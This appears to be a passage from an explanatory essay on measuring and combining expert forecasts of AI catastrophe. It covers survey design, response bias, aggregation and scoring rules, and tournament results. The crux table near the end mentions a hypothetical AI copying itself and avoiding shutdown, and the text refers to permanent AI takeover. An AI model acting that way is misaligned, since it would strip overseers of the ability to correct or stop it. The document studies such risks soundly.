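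Different people answered each version, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But the groups were large and random, so the most likely explanation is that mentioning loss of control made a catastrophe easier to imagine. The same thing happened when people judged a flood caused by an earthquake to be more likely than a flood from any cause.

Questions about dates produce even larger differences. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116, although the two events seem almost the same. In the 2024 round, the dates were 2042 and 2098.

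Estimates also depend on whether respondents are asked for a year or a probability. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year in which the chance of AI being able to do all tasks would reach 50%, the result was 17 years away, but when they named a year and asked for the probability, the 50% point was 34 years away. Any estimate of catastrophe "by 2050" depends partly on when people expect powerful AI, so it could also be somewhat sensitive to the form of the question.

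People sometimes change the event again when they repeat a result. On TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the researchers' median as about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". The survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, and it was not conditional on continuing to build AI. A respondent who answered 10% might have meant a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance of disempowerment. Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges in *FAQ*, a defence of its methods, that the share for literal extinction is unclear and may be low. Some respondents described other outcomes in their written comments.

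Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most. Answering in their own words, only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use. Responsible AI UK presents this as a corrective to media hype. The result suggests that most researchers aren't preoccupied with extinction, but it doesn't contradict the AI Impacts median, because a researcher can think extinction 10% likely and still worry more about misuse that is happening now.

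In the Cybernews survey, 30.4% of researchers found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. "Plausible" could mean anything from "not absurd" to "likely". The combined 63.7% is the share of researchers who chose either answer, not an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute made a related mistake itself. To avoid defining rapid progress precisely, it asked experts what share of LEAP panelists would say in 2030 that events most closely matched the rapid scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after a critic objected, as readers noted in the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

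An expert who was certain that exactly 23 of 100 panelists would choose the rapid scenario would answer 23%. An expert who thought there was a 23% chance that all 100 would choose it, and that otherwise none would, would give the same answer. The first expert gives almost no chance to a majority verdict of rapid progress, while the second gives it 23%. Using the 23% to combine LEAP's slow and rapid forecasts into an overall risk would treat these two experts as if they agreed.

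### Who is invited

AI researchers know more than most people about how AI works, but Grace and colleagues warn that these researchers may lack skill in forecasting or knowledge of politics and economics. Superforecasters have the opposite strengths. The tournament's AI experts gave extinction from AI a median probability about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. The gap alone doesn't show which group is right, since both may be wrong and the event may never happen.

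AI Impacts invites people to its surveys based on whether they have published research, which keeps its staff from picking those they agree with. This method also leaves out many people who build the most powerful systems. Leading AI companies have been publishing less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample, and Portfolio reports that their researchers are probably underrepresented in the 2024 survey.

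Self-selected audiences can give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event began, the median answer fell in the 40–60% range, about ten times the median in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and the mean was 50.5%. People who go to an evening about existential risk are probably more worried than average, which could explain much of the gap. Differences in the question may also have contributed, since the Harvard version added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development and offered ranges instead of a blank space, as may the more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

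Small surveys of invited experts are hard to summarize in a single number. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts for the chance that AI will cause extinction, or a comparable and permanent loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the chance at 60–80%, others thought it was low, and a third group replied that nobody knows enough to make an estimate. A median would leave out everyone who declined to give a number, even though they also expressed a view about the evidence. Inviting a few more mathematicians from the same department could also change the average noticeably.

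Who runs a survey may also affect the results. In the discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an earlier survey of people working on AI risk, some suggested that knowing who ran it had influenced the answers, or that people with lower estimates were more willing to have their names attached to them. AI Impacts tried different logos and affiliations on its 2022 invitations and found no systematic effect on how many people replied, but this doesn't show whether a logo changes their answers.

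### Who replies

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers for each of its last two surveys. About 15% took part in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Low response rates are common in large surveys, but they can seriously bias the results if people who fear AI are more likely to reply.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. In the 2024 round, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment when AI Impacts combined the three versions of the question. Suppose that such people were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. Their share of all the researchers invited would then be

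(0.51 / 2) / (0.51 / 2 + 0.49) ≈ 34%.

The true median would fall below 10%, though a third of the field would still give a figure of at least 10%. If these more worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the others, they would make up 26% of the field.

Grace gives several reasons to think the bias is small. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts offered payment and sent reminders to attract people with no special interest in risk. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, so few people can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited.

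Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the effects of machines smarter than humans. They are unlikely to have joined the survey out of concern about extinction, and their median was also 5%, so enthusiasm among AI safety researchers can't explain the 2023 result.

However, if people who have barely considered the question give the same median as everyone else, the median may reflect little expertise. It could be a default answer from people who think a catastrophe is unlikely but don't want to rule it out. In that case, the survey is good evidence that AI researchers as a group don't dismiss the danger, but much weaker evidence of how large it is. Grace makes a similar distinction and describes the numbers as rough estimates that should prompt closer study.

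Critics have also questioned the survey's connections. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses it alongside effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good and increasingly focuses on AI as a threat to humanity. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find and that much of it goes to paying respondents, which reduces bias. A funder's sympathies are a good reason to check the questions and the sampling, but we can't infer from them whether the answers are too high.

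### Round numbers

People usually give probabilities in round numbers such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, so the median can jump even when opinion has hardly changed. Suppose 52 people answer 5% and 48 answer 10%. The median is 5% and the mean is 7.4%. If three people switch from 5% to 10%, the median doubles to 10%, but the mean rises only to 7.55%.

Between the last two AI Impacts surveys, the median estimate doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by about an eighth. The doubling probably exaggerates how much researchers' views changed.

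Rounding could also obscure very small probabilities. A person who thinks extinction is almost impossible might write 1% because they think they should give a whole number. The tournament's organisers gave one group examples of low probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in *X*". The estimates fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, a change that would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

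Grace doubts that this undermines the surveys. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million would be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%, and many respondents gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as a rough way of writing a tiny number. She knows of only one experiment that found such a large effect. She adds that people who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines give similar or somewhat higher estimates. If the high numbers came only from confusion about percentages, careful thought should lower them.

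Those are good replies to the claim that everyone who says 5% means almost zero. But the lightning examples may have lowered answers, just as a blank percentage box raises them, and the experiment can't show which format better reflects what people believe. Someone whose estimate can change almost a millionfold with the format may have no settled belief for either question to measure.

### Agreement among language models

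Agreement between many sources is good evidence only if they could have disagreed. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general AI Impacts question five times at each available reasoning setting. The models' median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 human researchers.

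The similarity of the models' answers is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people who had studied the danger separately, because language models learn from much of the same text, including surveys and public debate about extinction. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and probably reflect an average of what people have written, along with developers' choices in training. The models' figure of 10% lies between the human median of 5% and the human mean of 16.2%.

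Statisticians can express the loss of information as an effective number of independent estimates. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, that number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

The correlation between errors, ρ, is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. If ρ were 0.5 for the 241 models, together they would be about as informative as two independent estimates, and adding another thousand models would barely change that.

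People can share mistakes because they read the same essays and hear the same talks. The researchers' mean in 2023 was 16.2%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points either side. That margin accounts for chance in who was sampled, but not for mistakes the researchers share. With a correlation of just 0.1 between their errors, 1,321 researchers would be worth about ten independent estimates. Nobody knows the real correlation, because measuring it would require knowing the true probability.

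Simple copying of published estimates doesn't explain some of Kauk's results. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Longer reasoning barely changed a model's best estimate but raised the top of its range. The higher estimates from more capable models might reflect better information about what AI can do, or just more influence from pessimistic writers in the training data. Newer models' estimates were also closer together, which would follow if the models shared more of their training data. Kauk suggests that developers leave published estimates out of a model's training data and see whether its estimate changes, which could help separate these explanations.

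### Combining different answers

Researchers who want a single estimate have to choose how to combine the answers, and the choice can greatly affect the result. If three forecasters put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 25%, the mean is 8.7% and the median is 1%.

A third method is the geometric mean of odds, which the essay *Dissolving AI Risk* applied to Carlsmith's steps. The odds here are 1/999, 1/99 and 1/3, and the cube root of their product is about 1/66.7, or a probability of about 1.5%.

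The next table shows what happens if one forecaster becomes more extreme.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 25% | 8.7% | 1% | 1.5% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 25% | 8.7% | 1% | 0.15% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 75% | 25.4% | 1% | 3.0% |

The mean is the right estimate if exactly one of the three forecasters has the correct view and each is equally likely to be that person. It depends mostly on the highest answers, so a few people who say 90% can raise it a lot, whether they are well informed or careless. An optimist who moves from 0.1% to 0.0001% barely changes it.

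The median is the middle answer, regardless of how far away the others are, so joke answers and typing errors have little effect on it. But it would also stay at 1% if the pessimist in the example found conclusive evidence of danger and raised their answer to 99%. The median makes most sense when extreme answers are more likely to be mistakes than to reflect evidence that others have missed.

The geometric mean of odds in effect averages the strength of each person's evidence on a scale where moving from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as moving from 1% to 9%. It assumes that someone who says one in a million has much stronger grounds for confidence than someone who says one in a thousand. There is little reason to believe this of survey respondents who answer in round numbers. A single answer of 0% also makes the result zero, however many people disagree. At least one in twenty researchers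 gave zero in the 2023 survey, so an analyst would have to replace the zeros with some small number, and the result would depend on the number chosen.

None of these rules works if the forecasters hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose all three start at 1%, and each then discovers a different, independent fact that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by five. Each will estimate 4.8%, and all three rules will give the same number. But someone who knew all three facts would multiply the odds by 125 and get 56%. If the forecasters had all discovered the same fact, 4.8% would be correct. To choose between 4.8% and 56%, an analyst needs to know whether the forecasters relied on the same evidence, and can't tell that from their percentages alone.

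AI Impacts combines researchers' answers differently for different questions. For the arrival of advanced AI, Grace and colleagues fit a probability distribution to each person's answers and take the mean of those distributions. For extinction, most people quote the median, which is 5%, but the mean is 16.2%. The 2023 data are public, so readers can combine the answers another way.

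## How the accuracy of forecasts can be checked

In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave extinction from AI a median probability about eight times as high as superforecasters did. A record of past accuracy could help a reader decide which group to believe. Weather forecasters build such a record quickly, because they find out every day whether it rained. Nobody can do the same for global catastrophes, so researchers have looked for other evidence of who forecasts well.

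### Calibration and scoring rules

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. One forecaster says 30% every day. Another says 60% on five of the days, including all three wet ones, and 0% on the other five. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second is much more useful to someone deciding when to carry an umbrella.

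The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. For each question, it takes the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's score is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the questions, so lower is better. The two weather forecasters score

(3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21

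(3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6² + 5 × 0²) / 10 = 0.12.

The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and again lower is better. If an event happens, the penalty is 0.51 for someone who gave it 60%, 4.6 for 1%, 6.9 for 0.1%, and infinite for 0%. The Brier penalties for 1% and 0.1% would be almost identical, at 0.980 and 0.998, so the logarithmic score better separates forecasters who disagree about small probabilities.

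Statisticians call both rules "proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. If someone believes an event has probability *q* but states *p*, their expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on what they state, so they do best when *p* equals *q*.

### Why rare events are hard to score

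Suppose two forecasters each answer 100 independent questions about possible disasters. One says 1% every time, the other says 0.1%, and none of the disasters happens. The chance of that record is 0.99^100, or 37%, if 1% is right, and 0.999^100, or 90%, if 0.1% is right. A reader who first thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should now give the 1% forecast a 29% chance and the 0.1% forecast a 71% chance, which is not enough to settle a tenfold disagreement. The record would become 20 times as likely under the lower forecast as under the higher one only after about 330 questions without a disaster.

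One disaster among the 100 would instead favor the forecaster who said 1%, because that record is about four times as likely if 1% was right as if the other forecast was. Their Brier scores would barely differ, at 0.00990 for the forecaster who said 1% and 0.00998 for the other.

Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have one question about this century rather than 100 independent questions. Splitting the century into decades wouldn't help much, since the same facts about AI affect every decade.

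Forecasts of extinction are even harder to check, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened. Every score will therefore come from a future without extinction, where the Brier penalty is *p*². The rule is then no longer proper, because a forecaster who cares only about the score should say 0%, whatever they believe. Survivors could score a forecast of a catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity, but people who made forecasts for 2100 may have to wait 74 years for the result. Researchers have therefore turned to questions that can be answered sooner.

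### The tournament's first results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) checks the tournament's forecasts against what happened. The tournament had 172 questions, and 38 had resolved by mid-2025. Those 38 concerned AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table uses figures from the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, to show the probability each group assigned to the outcome that occurred. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are standard tests of language models.

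| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts had expected an AI system to win Olympiad gold in 2030, and superforecasters had expected this in 2035 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024).

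In each row of the table, the experts gave the true outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, multiplying the ratios would give about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. But language models improved faster than either group expected, and this probably explains much of all four results, so the table is closer to one test of the two groups than to four.

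The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology, though both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

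Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could be due to chance. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A formula that predicts no change would do well on such questions until the year a catastrophe happened.

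The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median was more accurate than the no-change formula, but it was not more accurate than the trend.

The institute hoped to learn whose estimates of long-range risk to trust, so it compared people's accuracy on the resolved questions with the probabilities they gave for catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the comparison included all 169 participants, only a correlation of about 0.15 or more would have been significant, so the test could have missed a weak relationship. Still, the results give little reason to expect that excluding the less accurate half of the participants would change the estimate much.

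The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% probability and superforecasters gave it 1%. If he does affirm it, the experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given that outcome only 1.09 times as much probability as the experts did (99% against 91%), which is almost no evidence in their favour.

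### Progress in AI and harm from AI

Forecasters also underestimated AI outside the tournament. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of how well models would do on MATH and other tests. According to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, and the actual results fell at the far upper end of the ranges they had thought possible. Superforecasters from the company Hypermind were furthest off, while Steinhardt and users of the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

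A forecaster with this record should expect powerful AI sooner than before, but that doesn't settle how dangerous it would be. Suppose someone gives powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving this century and catastrophe a 2% chance if it does, for an overall probability of 1%. Learning that powerful AI was certain to arrive this century would raise the overall probability only to 2%. The conditional 2% depends on whether such systems would seek power, whether people could control them and how governments would respond, and a score on a mathematics test is little help in judging any of these.

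The two parts are partly linked, because rapid progress leaves less time to prepare. LEAP's experts thought catastrophe by 2100 was about five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. By that reasoning, an expert who came to expect rapid progress instead of slow progress should become considerably more worried.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends holding frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away and recording which kinds of forecaster do best. Such tournaments would produce many scores quickly. They would be more relevant to risk if they also included harms that happen every year, such as the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which LEAP has asked about. A good record on those losses would still be only indirect evidence that a forecaster's estimates of extinction are accurate.

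### Sceptics and worried experts work together

In April and May 2023, the institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI. It used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

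All 22 estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was narrower than usual. It covered only extinction, or a collapse that held the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover would not count if billions of people survived and the economy kept running.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two tried to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

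| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001–3% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4–65% | 2.4–55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about 5 percentage points, but the arguments may have contributed little to the change. Among the concerned participants, six lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to politicians and the public, whose response to AI risk had grown after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

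The narrow definition explains only part of the disagreement. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median estimate rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause either, since each side could summarise most of the other's best arguments. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project observed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one, that survival requires many things to go right. Soares made the same objection to Carlsmith's chain of steps, so the sceptics may have missed something important.

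### Questions that could change people's minds

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would change people's estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. They chose 33, nearly all due to resolve by 2030, for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and developed four for forecasts of about an hour.

For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of catastrophe if it was. The researchers calculated the chance of catastrophe after a no, using the rule that the two possibilities must average out to the person's present estimate. Take someone at 20% who thinks a yes is 35% likely and would then move to 28%. After a no, they should be at

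(20% − 0.35 × 28%) / 0.65 = 15.7%.

A question is informative if both answers are reasonably likely and at least one would change the estimate a lot. The table gives some of the results. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row don't have to average out exactly.

| Question, due by 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: catastrophe if yes / no |
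|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about AI risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

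The question about testers was the most promising for reducing the disagreement between the two sides. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, Rosenberg and colleagues expected its answer to narrow the gap between their estimates of the risk from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. A yes answer would make the median sceptic's estimate ten times as high, but the sceptics thought that answer very unlikely.

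A sceptic's low starting estimate limits how much the answer to any one question can be expected to change it. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can consistently expect at most a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The participants also considered one question at a time, and several surprising answers together could close more of the gap between their estimates.

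The answers to the question about mathematics support the distinction between progress and harm. The sceptics' probability that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030 was twice the concerned group's, but learning that it had done so would hardly change either group's estimate of catastrophe. Faster economic growth by 2030 or compulsory government testing of new models would not change the median person's estimate in either group.

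Of the questions due to be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each side was whether people it trusted would change their minds. Each side may have been deferring to those people, or reasonably guessing that they would change their views only after seeing strong new evidence. Either way, if everyone waits for their colleagues to move first, good evidence could take a long time to affect anyone's estimate.

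Some of the conditional estimates look unstable. One question concerned "escalating warning shots", in which AI causes two disasters with large and rising death tolls. In the ten-minute version, the concerned group's median probability of catastrophe if these disasters happened was 37%, well above its estimate if they didn't. In the longer version it was 17%, below its estimate if they didn't. The exact wording may have differed between the versions, but the reversal suggests that people had no settled view of whether such disasters would raise or lower the probability of catastrophe.

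By 2030 it should be clear which group forecast the near future more accurately, but the institute leaves open how far that should affect trust in forecasts for 2100. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic, 88% for the median concerned participant). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI, such as extinction or a halving of the population, at 30% over the next thousand years, not far below the concerned group's 40%. An uneventful period up to 2030 would therefore be compatible with either group's view of the following centuries.

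One reader of the institute's summary went further, writing that an argument that fails to persuade people selected for their forecasting record is probably not good enough to overcome the poor record of long, complicated arguments about the future. This has some merit, since the sceptics put in a great deal of time and had little to lose by changing their minds. But they had shown their skill on a different kind of question. In one large project that tested superforecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days. In the longest test that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, experts still beat simple base rates on some political questions 25 years ahead, but they were much less accurate than over two years or less. There is no comparable evidence for forecasts 75 years ahead.

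### Scoring forecasts against other forecasters

Researchers who can't wait for an outcome can compare a forecast with other people's opinions. The tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) paid bonuses to participants who gave persuasive reasons and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts. The institute wants to see whether people who are good at this are also right about events in 2030 and 2050.

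The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is weak evidence that the lower figures are correct. People often assume that others think as they do, so someone with a typical view can predict the typical answer without any special insight. More than half of the participants were superforecasters, who tended to give low estimates, so others with low estimates may have found the typical answer easier to guess.

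Scoring people against a panel can also reward them for hiding what they think. A forecaster who believes the chance of catastrophe is 10%, but expects the panel's median to be 2%, can expect to score best by answering 2%. The method rewards honest answers only if forecasters expect the panel to agree with them. If the panel's members are also trying to match other people, they could all settle on a figure that nobody believes.

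LEAP's question about rapid AI progress relied on a panel's later judgment of whether the world most closely resembled the slow, moderate or rapid scenario. Forecasters predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid one. The institute first reported this share as a probability and left out the words "most closely". Those words matter because a world that fell well short of the rapid scenario could still resemble it more than the other two.

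*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) separately objects that a predicted share of votes doesn't reveal the probability behind it. The institute defended the format, arguing that a panel's verdict lets it reward accuracy on a question that has no objective answer.

To recover a probability, a reader would need to know how reliably the experts expect the panel to judge. Suppose an expert thinks that 80% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario if it was really the closest match, and that 10% would choose it if it wasn't. If the expert's probability for the rapid scenario is *x*, the expected share is

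0.8*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*).

Setting this to 23% gives *x* ≈ 19%. If the expert instead expects 95% and 20%, the same answer implies a probability of 4%.

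## Stating uncertainty about the probability itself

Readers can't tell from a forecast of 4% alone whether it took a month of work or was a quick guess, or whether the reasoning behind it is sound. A forecaster can adjust the probability to account for possible mistakes, or report the uncertainty separately as a distribution, an interval or a pair of numbers.

### Model error

Model error is the chance that the reasoning or model behind an estimate is itself wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that calculates the probability of a catastrophe as one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report contains no serious mistake. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

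P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

The calculation for safety cases above has the same form. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, then

P(X) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3 ≈ 1.001 × 10^−6,

or just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers would still escape retraction. The mistake can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test knew the physics, but their model left out a reaction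 involving lithium-7, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric.

Particle colliders are the main test case in *Probing the Improbable*. Some people feared that a collider in New York State could create "strange matter" that would turn the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the Moon or the stars, and one analysis put the probability of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%.

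The safety argument did contain a mistake, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out after the collider had run for five years. Physicists had not accounted for the observation selection effect, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than they had assumed. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected calculation put the probability below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original bound. Finding a flaw in an argument doesn't always raise the estimate.

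Physicists gave three arguments that the Large Hadron Collider would not create a dangerous black hole. Black holes that small should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have shown whether they were dangerous. If both arguments failed, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Together, the arguments are much stronger than any one alone, because disaster requires all three to fail.

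Ord and colleagues still thought the safety argument insufficient. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the collider could kill 6.5 billion people, the probability of disaster must stay below 1.5 in 10 million. With a 1-in-10,000 chance that the argument is flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good argument for a figure that low. A physicist could reply that a flaw in the argument doesn't make disaster likely, since disaster would still require several speculative ideas about physics to be true. The dispute is then about P(X | not A), the probability of disaster someone would give without the argument, and the formula doesn't help in choosing it.

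The formula gives stronger reason to doubt extremely small estimates. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the black hole analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Even a one-in-a-billion chance that the analysis is flawed, combined with a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster if it is, would give a probability of 10^−18, which is 10^22 times as large as 10^−40.

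### What model error does to AI estimates

Unlike arguments in particle physics, arguments about AI don't rest on a well-tested theory, so a 10% chance of a serious flaw seems modest. The next table uses that figure and assumes, for illustration, a 5% probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The last column gives the lowest and highest results as that 5% varies from 0 to 100%.

| Estimate from the argument | Overall probability | Possible range |
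|---|---|---|
| one in a billion | 0.5% | 0–10% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 0.9–10.9% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 9–19% |
| 99.99% | 90.5% | 90–99.99% |

Allowing for a flaw in the argument behind an estimate changes extreme estimates most and hardly changes an estimate of 10%. The lowest figure among the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration was one in a billion. At the other end, someone who shares Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% would need to put the chance of a flaw below about 1 in 9,500, even if the argument implied certain doom.

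The correction moves every estimate towards the probability a person would give without the argument. Someone who puts that probability at 1 in 10,000 would raise the one-in-a-billion estimate only to about 1 in 100,000. Model error is therefore a reason to avoid extreme confidence in either direction, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous.

Critics say that if tiny probabilities of disaster counted, people could never do anything, because even dropping a pencil might somehow end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the objection hardly applies to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

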